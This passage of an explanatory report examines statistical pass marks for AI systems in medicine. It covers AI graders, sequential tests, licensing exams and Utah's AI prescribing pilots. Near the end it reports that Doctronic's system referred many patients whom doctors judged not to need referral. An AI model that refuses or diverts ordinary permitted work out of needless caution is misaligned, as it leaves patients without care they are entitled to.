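| Detects 90%, 5% false alarms | 1.15 | 1.69 |
| Detects 100%, 5% false alarms | 1.19 | 1.95 |
| Detects 90%, 1% false alarms | 1.73 | 3.71 |
| Like a second HealthBench physician (51% and 15%) | 1.01 | 1.05 |

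Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few failures, because nearly all the answers are acceptable. The last row is only a rough guide, because the physicians judged single criteria, which replies failed 23% of the time.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the AI grader agrees with the experts no more often than the system passes, no unbiased method can more than double the value of a random sample of expert marks, however many AI marks it uses. A grader that passed every answer would agree with the experts exactly as often as the system passes. To avoid this limit on a system that is right 99% of the time, the AI grader would therefore have to agree with the experts on more than 99% of answers. The grader in the third row of the table agrees with them on only 98.9%.

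In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that experts had judged, the factor stayed below 2 except where leading models graded a much weaker one. They expect larger savings where judging an answer is much easier than writing it, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised grader. Checking whether an answer mentions the court deadline may be such a task, but weighing caution against access is unlikely to be.

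They also show why uncorrected AI marks are risky for the best systems. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a system correctly answers every question the AI grader would, plus some others. The grader marks those extra correct answers wrong, so a better system gets a lower score.

### CELEUS: AI scores inside a sequential test

According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assumes that earlier results don't affect which cases the evaluator samples. *CELEUS* (2026) avoids this assumption by combining AI scores with an e-process, the running bet that lets a tester stop at any time.

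The evaluator begins with a fixed pool of cases. A small model guesses the mark for each answer, and these guesses, called surrogate scores, do not change during the test. At each step, the evaluator picks a case, favouring those where the guess seems most likely to be wrong, and obtains its true mark. The evaluator then estimates the failure rate over the whole pool, using true marks for the cases already evaluated and guesses for the rest. As in the method of Wu and colleagues, this estimate is corrected by the gap between the newest true mark and its guess, adjusted for the chance of picking that case. As in the method of Hsu and Shekhar, a betting procedure rules out possible failure rates one by one, and the evaluator stops when the remaining interval is narrow enough.

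Poor guesses make the test longer but do not invalidate it. In a simulation with a permitted error rate of 5%, the CELEUS interval missed the true value 2.1% of the time, while an earlier method that learned from its own results during testing missed it 16.1% of the time.

On three sets of questions (short-text sentiment, news topics and the academic subjects in MMLU), CELEUS needed 54% to 62% fewer marks than a standard e-process to reach an interval five points wide. It needed 18% to 37% fewer than a version of itself with no surrogate scores and purely random selection, which is a better measure of what the surrogate scores and the choice of cases contribute. The smallest of these tests still took over 3,000 marks. This can't be compared with the 122 marks that the clinic's gambler needs on average to pass a 1% system, because CELEUS estimates an unknown rate instead of testing whether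 it is below 5%.

A clinic would face two further difficulties. First, the interval has to allow for the chance that the pool is unrepresentative, and this allowance depends on the size of the pool, not the number of expert marks. With the published settings, it is about 0.6 points either way for the 68,221 cases in the sentiment test, but 3.3 points for a pool of 2,000. So even if a clinic's doctors marked all 2,000 answers, a system that failed 5% of them would get an interval from about 1.7% to 8.3%, which is wider than five points. A system that failed 1% would get an interval from 0 to about 4.3%, which is narrower because it can't extend below zero. Second, CELEUS assumes that each case has one fixed mark, which is true of the three question sets but often not of medical advice.

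### Correction to whose verdict?

In the earlier example of a system whose answers divide the experts, two thirds of them reject 1% of the answers, and the stricter third rejects 5%, including all of that 1%. Suppose an AI grader reproduces the larger group's verdicts perfectly. It detects every failure and raises no false alarms by that group's standard, but the same marks give a detection rate of 20% by the stricter group's standard.

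The corrected failure rate is 1% if the larger camp supplies the expert marks, 5% if the stricter camp does, and about 2.3% if the experts are drawn at random from both. All three corrections are statistically sound, but each estimates the failure rate as judged by the experts who supplied the marks. More AI marks would make each estimate more precise but would not bring the three closer together. Feng, Shen and colleagues say that their test certifies a system relative to its human annotators, and they leave tasks where annotators disagree to future work.

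An AI grader can also hide a dispute. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 AI graders mark 15 Thai bar exam answers that three examiners had marked. On the ten answers where the marking rules were clear, people and AI graders largely agreed. On the three answers that omitted the decisive provision, 22 of the 26 AI graders gave scores in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none reproduced the strict examiner's reading. Three leading models agreed with each other far more than the examiners did (an alpha of 0.77 against 0.36), but only because they shared the majority's view. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing an AI grader by its agreement with a human panel, as is usual, would rule out any grader that shared the minority's view.

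An AI grader could still apply the minority's criterion once somebody has written it down. The Thai rules did not cover a missing provision, and a strict examiner could add a sentence that settles the point. A clinic could do the same for each camp, with one rubric that requires immediate antibiotics for an ear infection and another that requires waiting. The AI grader would then mark all 5,000 answers under both. That would take a doctor about 1,700 hours, and few doctors would be eager to apply a rubric they reject. The clinic would learn how often the camps' verdicts differ and on which kinds of question, and could publish a separate verdict for each criterion.

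However, the AI grader's own errors can look like disputes. Suppose both camps reject the same 1% of answers. Under each rubric, the grader catches 90% of the answers that should be rejected and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest, and its errors under the two rubrics are independent. Its two verdicts will still differ on 9.6% of answers. If the stricter camp rejects a further 4% of answers, the figure rises only to 12.6%. So the clinic needs experts from each camp to mark a random subset by their own rubric. It can then correct the rate of disagreement by prediction-powered inference, just as it corrects a failure rate. This takes two sets of expert marks instead of one, but far fewer marks than if experts graded every answer by both rubrics.

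Because AI marking is cheap, it might also help to measure d, the share of cases in which no possible answer satisfies both camps. The system could write twenty answers to each question, and the AI grader could check whether any of them passes both rubrics. Experts would have to check any answer it found, because even if all twenty answers failed exactly one rubric, a grader with these error rates would pass at least one of them on both rubrics about 86% of the time.

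AI graders also make it easy to try many rubrics and keep the one that gives the best result, so the stricter bar for choosing among listed rubrics matters more here than with human graders. Choosing among AI graders raises the same problem. Feng, Shen and colleagues warn that a clinic must either select its AI grader on data other than the expert marks it uses for the test, or correct for the selection.

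Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) propose in *LLJ Cards* that anyone who uses an AI grader should document these choices. Their five cards contain 45 questions on the context, the criteria, the trials of different graders, the final set-up and its evaluation. The cards adapt the same framework for measuring disputed concepts that Wallach and colleagues used. Several questions bear directly on a dispute, including how the users validated their criteria, what the criteria miss, whose values they embed, and whether the criteria changed after the users had tuned the grader.

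Completed cards would let a buyer see that a hospital had corrected its AI grader with marks from only one school of paediatrics, or had relaxed a criterion after a trial run. But none of the 45 questions asks specifically for the detection and false-alarm rates, and a clinic could answer them all honestly and still have a poor grader. The clinic would also have to measure both rates again whenever it revised the rubric, because a grader that reliably notices a missing deadline may be much worse at noticing a list of warning signs that a worried patient couldn't use.

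## Who sets the pass mark, and how is it set for human professionals?

Somebody has to decide how many failures are too many, whether a doctor or an AI model does the grading. The clinic had to choose a limit on the failure rate and the risk of false acceptance it would tolerate. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what kind of judgement these choices involve, and the professions that license people have had to find ways of making them.

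### How bad would each mistake be?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that accepting a hypothesis requires judging how bad it would be to be wrong. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so whoever accepts it has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on the consequences of a mistake. In Rudner's examples, both from industrial quality control, we want far more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting a hypothesis inductive risk.

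Suppose half of the systems on offer fail in 1% of cases and the other half fail in 5%, and the clinic grades 181 answers whatever pass mark it uses. If the clinic can say how many times worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection, it can choose the pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

| Failures allowed | Chance of accepting a 5% system | Chance of rejecting a 1% system | Best if a false acceptance is this many times as bad as a false rejection |
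|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 27.2% | 12 to 64 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 10.9% | 2.4 to 12 |
| 4 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 0.45 to 2.4 |
| 5 | 10.7% | 1.0% | 0.09 to 0.45 |

With this mix of systems, a clinic that allows four failures is implicitly treating false acceptances and false rejections as about equally bad. A hospital that considers a false acceptance twenty times worse than a false rejection should allow only two failures, even though it will then reject more than a quarter of the good systems. The best pass mark also depends on the mix. If only one system in ten is bad, allowing four failures is best when a false acceptance is about 4 to 21 times as bad as a false rejection.

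Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to the stages before the final decision. She examined studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in laboratory animals, in which researchers must choose how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals counts as a real effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms about harmless chemicals but misses more harmful ones. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, reduces both errors. Douglas observes that researchers usually take the standard from their field's habits or their statistics software. She finds the same risk of error in how they classify their data and interpret their results.

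Graders of advice take these risks with every borderline answer. A doctor grading an answer may be unsure whether "come back if you're worried" is clear enough. Passing it risks approving a careless system, and failing it risks losing a useful one. But Douglas gives values only an indirect role. They help decide how much error is tolerable but never count as evidence, so a clinic's wish to shorten its waiting list is no reason to believe that an answer is correct.

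### Could a certifier just report the evidence?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, but concluded that scientists should therefore not accept hypotheses. They should state how probable each one is and let other people act on that. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a sample test. The evidence might be strong enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. Any single verdict from the scientist, safe or unsafe, will therefore be wrong for either the doctor or the vet. Using the strictest standard for everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for the vet.

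Rudner had already answered a version of this. He wrote that stating that the probability is 95% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 95%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he admitted that his own view had serious difficulties. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that Rudner had confused deciding what to do with deciding what to believe, and that only deciding what to do requires values. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, defend Rudner's side for risk assessment because research involves trade-offs that no formal method can settle.

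A certifier of AI systems could follow Jeffrey part of the way by announcing a limit on the failure rate instead of a pass. If 2 of the 181 answers fail, it could announce that the failure rate is below 3.4%, at 95% confidence. A telephone service for minor complaints that tolerates 5% would buy the system, but an emergency department that tolerates 2% would not. The buyers would then set the pass mark, but they would not decide which answers failed. Douglas made this point in reply to Jeffrey, arguing that scientists run some of the risks long before they report a result, where the people who use it can't see them. The buyers would also lack the probability that the hypothesis is true, which Jeffrey wanted them to have and which, as Dodge and Romig saw, no acceptance test can supply by itself.

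A regulator has even less room to avoid deciding. Where the law forbids the sale of an unlicensed system, declining to decide keeps the system off the market. Levi's distinction doesn't help, because granting a licence is an action. Jeffrey granted that in quality control the context usually makes clear which action is at stake. He also mentioned a second way out, making a separate decision for each use. A regulator could do that by licensing a system to advise on minor ailments but not on chest pain, with a different pass mark for each.

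### An "appropriate level of accuracy"

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires systems it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but it gives no figure. The European Commission has explained that accuracy here means a system's ability to do its intended task, not a particular statistic. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) found no adopted standard, guideline or court decision that defines what is appropriate. They describe four choices that determine this in practice, and illustrate them with software that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin.

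A developer has to choose a metric. Suppose that 200 people in 100,000 have a melanoma. A program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 99.8% of the time. A program that finds 180 of the 200 melanomas and raises a false alarm for 5% of the healthy people is right 95% of the time, although it is obviously more useful. It scores lower because plain accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss weighting one error more heavily than the other. In this example, the second program comes out ahead if a missed melanoma counts as at least 28 false alarms. They add that any such weight assumes we can measure a patient's death against the time of a busy dermatology department, which some ethicists deny.

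Developers must then decide whether to merge several metrics into one score. The second program finds 90% of melanomas, but only about one alarm in 29 is real. Its F1 score, a popular combined measure, would be 0.07, and a reader couldn't work out either figure from that score alone. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour separate figures for transparency, but note that the developer must then set a threshold for each one.

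Developers must also choose the test cases. Getting the right proportion of every combination of sex, age group, skin colour and diagnosis takes a very large collection of images. Most developers instead balance each property separately, which can leave very few black women in the test and hide a fault that affects them. If a patient contributed several photographs, the developer must also decide whether to sample patients or photographs.

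Finally, somebody sets the threshold. If the program replaces yearly checks by a dermatologist for patients at high risk, it should probably do better than dermatologists. If it only adds a check for people who would otherwise see a general practitioner, a lower threshold may be enough. The developer must also say whether only the measured score has to clear the threshold or the whole range of uncertainty around it does too. That choice would have decided the outcome for the oil-platform software that Albertini and colleagues tested.

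These decisions fall mainly to the company that sells the system. Most providers may assess their own compliance if they document and justify their metrics. Some products need an outside assessor, and national authorities can impose fines later. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to prescribe a procedure and leave the hard choices to providers. There is some time to improve on that because an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

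Melanoma is also easier to test because each image has a reference label, which is partly why Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues picked it. Advice about an ear infection has no label that every doctor accepts, so a provider would have to choose a criterion before making any of the four choices, and could choose the criterion its system meets best.

### Can a calculation of social benefit set the mark?

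Economists and computer scientists have tried to design approval procedures around the benefits and costs to society. Artola Velasco and colleagues, whose rule for multiplying evidence from successive trials appeared earlier, later asked how a regulator could stop developers from abandoning promising drugs. In their model, the regulator offers to repay part of the cost of the trials if the drug is approved, and the developer decides after each trial whether to continue.

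In one simulation, an antibiotic worked in 65% of cases, against a benchmark of 50%. The developer could run up to four trials with up to 200 patients each. Approval was worth $240 million to the developer and $2 billion to society. The best subsidy repaid 10.8% of the costs, which raised the benefit to society by about 5.5% over no subsidy and cut the developer's chance of giving up by about 22%. The gain was over 35% compared with allowing only one large trial, even with the best subsidy for that arrangement.

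None of this determines what the pass mark should be, because the regulator fixes the 50% benchmark and the 5% limit on false approvals before the calculation starts. In the formula, society gains the same amount from every approved drug, including one that doesn't work, so only the 5% limit accounts for the harm done by a bad drug. Without that limit, the formula's best policy would be to approve everything immediately. To derive the pass mark from the calculation, somebody would have to put a figure on the harm of a bad approval, as the clinic did for the table above, and choosing that figure would be the value judgement.

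### Judges who picture a barely competent candidate

To set a pass mark, examiners of human professionals ask experienced practitioners how well someone who only just deserves to pass would do. The usual method is named after William Angoff, an American testing specialist who described it in 1971. Examiners rarely try to quantify how bad mistakes would be.

Each judge imagines a barely competent candidate and estimates, for each exam question, the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. A question about a common drug might get 95%, and one about a rare complication 40%. A judge's estimates add up to the score that judge expects from the barely competent candidate, and the average across all the judges becomes the proposed pass mark. If five judges arrive at 62, 66, 68, 70 and 74 out of 100, the proposed pass mark is 68. Their spread implies a standard error of 2 points, so another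 five judges from the same pool could easily have arrived at 64 or 72.

Most exam boards now use modified versions, in which the judges discuss their estimates, see how real candidates did on the questions, and revise. The American nursing regulators do this with panels of nurses from different regions and specialties, including some in their first year of practice. Discussion brings the judges' estimates closer together, though this may be partly because some judges defer to others. A more basic weakness is that the judges estimate probabilities for an imaginary candidate, and they may not all imagine the same one.

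The exam already has an answer key, so Angoff's judges don't have to decide which answers are correct. Examiners normally drop questions whose key the experts can't agree on. The judges disagree about how much a new nurse needs to know, whereas the two doctors in the dispute over antibiotics for a child's ear infection disagree about the correct answer itself.

### A nursing exam that stops when it is sure

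Nurses in the United States have taken a sequential test since 1994. The exam has 85 to 150 questions and a five-hour limit, according to the *2026 NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* from the national council of nursing regulators (NCSBN, 2026). ATI (2026), a company that prepares nursing students for the exam, says 15 of the questions are unscored trial questions, so the result depends on 70 to 135 answers.

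On the NCLEX, a computer picks each question based on the candidate's earlier answers, with harder questions after a right answer and easier ones after a wrong answer. It places candidates and questions on a single scale, on which a candidate has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question at their own level. The passing standard is a point on this scale. According to Good Nurse's guide for candidates, *What Score Do You Need to Pass the NCLEX in 2026?*, the exam ends once there is 95% certainty that the candidate is above the standard, or 95% certainty that they are below it.

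If we treat every question as either right or wrong and well matched to the candidate, then after 70 scored answers the computer can pass someone who would get more than about 60% of standard-level questions right and fail someone who would get less than about 40% right. After 135 answers, those figures are about 57% and 43%. Clear cases therefore finish early, as in Wald's test, and borderline candidates get the longest exams.

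Unlike Wald's test, the exam has a maximum length, which is 150 questions. If a candidate reaches it without a clear result, the computer drops the 95% requirement and passes anyone whose estimated ability is above the standard, however slightly. A candidate exactly at the standard therefore passes about half the time, whereas a system exactly at the clinic's limit passes 4.9% of the time. A candidate a little below the standard, who would answer 45% of standard-level questions correctly, has about a 12% chance of passing. Candidates who fail can retake the exam after 45 days, and that candidate would have nearly an even chance of passing at least once in five attempts, even without improving.

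So a "95% rule" can describe two different policies. When the result is in doubt, the clinic fails the system, while the nursing exam goes by its best estimate. The exam's policy treats failing an adequate nurse as about as bad as passing an inadequate one, unless the regulators have set the standard higher to compensate. The regulators have respectable reasons for their choice, since candidates have spent years in training and hospitals are short of nurses, but a company submitting software has a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt.

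The regulators make these decisions in a fixed order and mostly in public. Under the timetable in NCSBN (2025), one panel of judges met in July 2025 to recommend the 2026 standard for registered nurses, another met in September for practical nurses, and the board of directors acted in December. Becker's Hospital Review's *What's new to NCLEX?* reports that the board now also considers a survey of nursing teachers and employers. Blueprint Prep's *Everything You Need to Know About the New 2026 NCLEX-RN Test Plan* states that the review left the standard unchanged.

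The pass rate can change even when the standard stays the same. In December 2022 the board voted to keep the standard for the redesigned exam introduced in April 2023, and NCSBN (2022) quoted its president calling the standard appropriate for safe entry-level practice. Among first-time candidates educated in the United States, the pass rate then rose from 79.9% in 2022 to 88.6% in 2023. Candidates may have prepared better, or the new format may have suited them. The pass rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, and the same problem arises when a new generation of AI systems does better on a medical benchmark.

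### Sampling lawyers' files

Legal aid in England and Wales comes closer to the clinic's problem, because its reviewers judge advice that lawyers gave to real clients. The Legal Aid Agency pays firms to advise people who can't afford a lawyer. Experienced practitioners with special training read a sample of a firm's case files and assess each one against written criteria, such as how well the lawyer gathered the facts and whether the advice was sound. They then give the firm one rating from 1 (excellence) to 5 (failure in performance), where 3 is threshold competence. Firms must be rated 3 or better, and those that aren't can lose their contracts.

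The reviewer gives an overall rating instead of counting failures against a limit. This lets the reviewer allow for a file that took a defensible but unusual line, and distinguish an untidy file from a missed deadline. But nobody can calculate in advance how likely the rating is to be wrong. Either way, the sample of files is too small to show much about rare mistakes. If a reviewer read 15 files and found nothing wrong, the firm could still be mishandling up to 18% of its cases, at 95% confidence.

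The scheme depends heavily on the reviewers' consistency. They train together and the organisers compare their ratings, but there seems to be little published evidence of how often two reviewers give the same firm the same rating. Markers of legal exams agree only modestly, which is a reason for caution. Errors matter most at the line between 3 and 4. Suppose one reviewer in eight would give a certain firm a 4 and the rest would give it a 3. If the agency sends a new reviewer before it acts, the firm has a 1 in 64 chance of getting two 4s. If it sends the same reviewer back, and that reviewer disapproves of how the firm works, the second rating will probably be a 4 as well.

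### What carries over to AI systems

The clinic could use Angoff's method to set its own limit. Suppose a panel judges that a barely competent doctor would give an unacceptable answer to 2% of the 100 easiest cases, 8% of 60 harder ones and 20% of the 21 hardest. That doctor would fail 11 of the 181 cases on average. If the clinic copies the nursing exam, it will pass any system with 11 failures or fewer, and a system exactly as good as this doctor will pass slightly more than half the time. If the clinic wants 95% confidence that the system is better than this doctor, it can allow only 5 failures. The panel's estimates therefore support either limit, depending on whether the clinic gives the system the benefit of the doubt.

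The judges would also have to estimate how strict the graders are. If experts reject 8% of a competent professional's answers, as assumed earlier, that professional would have only about one chance in five of passing with a limit of 11 failures. Angoff's method also doesn't settle a disputed criterion. A judge who thinks waiting two days is bad advice will expect more doctors to fail the question about the ear infection, and averaging this judge's estimate with that of a colleague who disagrees gives a pass mark that fits neither criterion.

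The nursing exam includes unscored questions so that NCSBN can learn how a new question performs before it affects anybody's result. A clinic could easily do the same with a draft criterion. It could mark answers on the criterion without counting the marks, and adopt it for the next test once the graders have stopped revising it. Criteria drift during the trial would then not affect the test result.

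Copying the adaptive part would be much riskier. It works because questions that are hard for one candidate are generally hard for others, so someone who can manage a complicated drug interaction can almost certainly read a temperature chart, and the exam can skip that question. AI systems do not reliably follow the human order of difficulty. A system that answered hard questions well would keep getting hard questions, and the exam might never reveal that the system fails some easy ones. Testing on a random sample of ordinary cases is slower, but it does not depend on a shared order of difficulty.

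Exams for human professionals can also be short because they are only part of the check. NCSBN describes its exam results as an important component of the decision to license a nurse. Before the exam, teachers have usually watched the nurse with patients for hundreds of hours. Afterwards, the nurse works beside senior colleagues who notice mistakes, and can lose the licence for harming patients. The 70 to 135 scored answers mostly confirm what others have already seen. They support a prediction about a whole career only because people who reason well about these questions tend to reason well about similar ones. Nobody has comparable grounds for predicting how a new AI system will perform from its answers to an exam.

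Discipline also works differently for AI systems. When a regulator suspends a careless nurse, the other nurses on the ward keep working. Every copy of an AI system has the same fault, so the fault may have affected patients in hundreds of clinics before anyone complains, and suspending the system removes the whole service at once. The threat of suspension or a lawsuit makes a nurse more careful, but with AI that threat can only influence the company that sells the software or the hospital that uses it.

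For an AI system, the nearest equivalent of a nurse's supervised training is a period in which doctors check each decision before it takes effect, and the system gains more independence based on its record. Utah has set pass marks for an AI system that renews prescriptions under such a scheme.

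## What have regulators' sampled tests of AI systems shown?

Utah lets companies try AI products that its laws would otherwise forbid. A company signs an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and for 12 months the state does not enforce certain licensing rules as long as the company follows an agreed safety plan. Under some of these agreements, an AI system decides whether a patient gets a prescription. Doctors first check every decision before it takes effect, then check decisions afterward, and finally check only a sample. This works much like an acceptance test, because the results of these checks determine whether the system may continue with less supervision.

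The table compares three of the pilots.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews about 190 common medicines | Renews psychiatric medicines | Prescribes eight acne treatments |
| Doctors check before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctors check after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
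| Doctors check a sample | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
| Required agreement with doctors | No figure | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, and no missed "hard stop" |

The state seems to have released detailed results only for Doctronic, whose agreement has no numerical pass mark.

### Doctronic's missing pass mark

Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. The system then either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. It may not change a dose, start a new treatment or renew controlled drugs.

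The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, lists benchmarks for each phase but gives no number for any of them. The first-phase benchmarks are the share of requests the AI approves, the rate at which doctors agree with it, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. Later phases add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and how satisfied patients are.

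The state has therefore fixed a sample size but no pass mark, so nobody can draw an operating characteristic curve for the test. A system that doctors contradict in 10% of cases might or might not advance. Leaving the pass mark open has some merit, because nobody had run such a pilot before, so officials had little basis for choosing a number, and they can cancel the agreement at any time. But they can't say how likely they are to approve a bad system, and they will choose the standard after seeing the results.

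Accounts also differ on the size of the first phase. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients in total, and Stanford researcher Michelle Mello reads it that way in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). But Fortune and Medical Economics (both 2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement lists medicines in at least nine classes, so this would mean at least 2,250 reviews.

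The difference matters to a patient who takes blood thinners, one of the classes. If 250 cases were spread evenly over nine classes, about 28 would involve blood thinners. Agreement on all 28 would show only that doctors disagree with the system on fewer than about 10% of such cases, at 95% confidence. Agreement on all 250 cases in a sample drawn only from that class would lower the limit to 1.2%.

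### How strict are Legion's pass marks?

Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. It must refer patients to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with it on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

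The system must exceed 98% agreement, and 245 out of 250 is exactly 98%, so it passes the first phase with at most 4 disagreements. In the second phase it may have at most 9. The table shows how a system's chance of passing depends on how often doctors would disagree with it in the long run.

| True disagreement rate | At most 4 in 250 | At most 9 in 1,000 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
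| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 13% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

A system with a true disagreement rate of 2%, right at the limit, would pass the 98% mark 44% of the time. Four disagreements in 250 is a pass, but the state can conclude from it only that the true rate is below about 3.6%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 2%, it could allow only one disagreement.

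With a 2% disagreement rate, this system would almost certainly fail the 99% mark, but only after doctors had reviewed renewals that patients had already received. Doctors would oppose about 20 of those 1,000 decisions. A fairly good system, with a 1% disagreement rate, would also fail more than half the time. To pass 95% of the time, a system would need a disagreement rate of about 0.54%.

If Legion could retest on the next 250 requests after each failure, a system with a 3% disagreement rate would have a 42% chance of meeting the 98% mark within four attempts.

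As with the 181-case plan, a competent doctor might also fail Legion's first phase. Renewals are simpler than most medical advice, but a doctor whose reviewers objected to 5% of their renewals would have about a 0.5% chance of passing. The state could measure how often reviewers object to doctors' renewals by having doctors review a mix of one another's and the AI's, without knowing which are which.

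### Nolla's lower mark for acne creams

Nolla Health's system writes new prescriptions as well as renewals. Adults with mild or moderate acne scan their faces with an app, which scores the severity, checks their medical history and chooses a treatment. HealthDay (2026) reports that the pilot covers only creams, gels and other treatments applied to the skin, whose side effects are mostly redness, dryness or peeling. Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, and the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards, in weekly reviews.

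Nolla must reach at least 95% agreement to advance, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). It must also catch every "hard stop", meaning a patient who doesn't qualify for the drug and whom the system should send straight to a doctor.

With 100 prescriptions, the agreement rule allows 5 disagreements. A system with a true disagreement rate of exactly 5% passes 62% of the time, one with 8% passes 18% of the time, and one with 10% passes 6% of the time. Like the nursing exam, the rule is lenient in borderline cases, which is easier to defend for acne cream than for heart medicine.

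How strictly the hard-stop rule tests a system depends on how many unsuitable patients happen to turn up. If 5 of the first 100 patients have a hard stop, a system that misses one hard stop in five on average still has a 33% chance of catching them all. If 20 of the next 400 have one, its chance falls to about 1%. The state could make the early test stricter by adding invented patients who should not receive the drug.

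The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already* reports that two physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. The test therefore needs a rule for cases in which only one of them objects. Suppose each physician objects to 3% of prescriptions and shares half of those objections with the other. If an objection from either counts as a disagreement, the disagreement rate is 4.5% and the system has a 70% chance of meeting the 95% mark. If only a joint objection counts, the rate is 1.5% and the system nearly always passes.

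### Six agreement rates for one system

Doctronic's published figures show how much a result can depend on what counts as agreement. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes data the state released from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought the referral was necessary in 69% of them and overcautious in 31%.

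Out of every 100 cases, doctors wanted more information in 6 or 7 that the AI would have renewed. In another 8 or 9, the AI referred patients whom the doctors would not have referred. The agreement rate is about 85% if both kinds of difference count, and about 94% if the AI's overcaution is excused. The state's AI office leans towards excusing it, at least for now, saying that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

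The company has publicly claimed higher figures, including 97% agreement with doctors in the pilot. Before the pilot, it relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, whose authors included Doctronic's founders. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%.

The next table applies Legion's first pass mark to each figure, as if that figure were the system's true agreement rate. Doctronic did not have to meet this mark.

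| What counts as agreement | Agreement rate | Chance of at most 4 disagreements in 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Same diagnosis, 500-case study | 81% | Practically zero |
| Same decision, all pilot cases | 85% | Practically zero |
| Doctor accepts the renewal, pilot renewals only | 91% | Practically zero |
| Same decision or an overcautious referral, all pilot cases | 94% | Under 0.1% |
| Company's public figure for the pilot | 97% | 13% |
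| Matching treatment plan, 500-case study | 99.2% | 95% |

Only the last figure would give the system a good chance of passing, and it comes from a different task. A clinician treating a new complaint by video has to work out what is wrong, while someone renewing a blood-pressure prescription has to notice whether anything has changed. The 500-case study also used a broad standard for matching treatment plans. The diagnoses differed in about 95 cases but the treatment plans differed in only 4, so at least 90 cases counted as agreement on treatment despite different diagnoses. That may be reasonable, since two viral infections can call for the same rest and fluids. Experts who reviewed the cases with different diagnoses preferred the AI's performance in 36.1% of them, so some of the disagreements were probably the clinician's mistakes.

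Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the study's data impressed the Department of Commerce before the pilot. Fortune presents 99.2% as the rate at which the system matches clinicians' decisions but does not give the lower figure for diagnosis.

The company's 97% may be higher than the state's 91% because it includes later cases, because the system improved, or because the company defined agreement differently. Counting two thirds of the cases in which doctors wanted more information as agreements would raise 91% to 97%. Without a written rule for what counts as agreement, the state and the company could both have reported their figures honestly.

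An agreement rate can also hide the errors that matter most. If doctors would have renewed the prescription whenever they called a referral overcautious, a system that renewed everything would have agreed with them in about 74% of cases. In the remaining 26% or so, doctors wanted something more before renewal, and the AI recommended renewal in about a quarter of these. For a patient whose medicine has become unsafe, that quarter matters more than the overall agreement rate of 85%. But a renewal would not necessarily have caused harm just because the doctor wanted a laboratory result first.

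The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from the pilot's early months, reports that Doctronic rated each disagreement for medical risk on a published scale and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". If only serious risks counted, the system would have had a perfect record at that point, though only by the company's own ratings.

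If only renewals counted, a system could also achieve excellent agreement by referring every difficult case to a doctor and renewing only the easiest tenth. Counting unnecessary referrals as failures encourages risky renewals. Publishing the two agreement rates separately, along with the share of cases referred, avoids both problems. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to report these figures to the state.

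### Who judges the AI, and what do they see?

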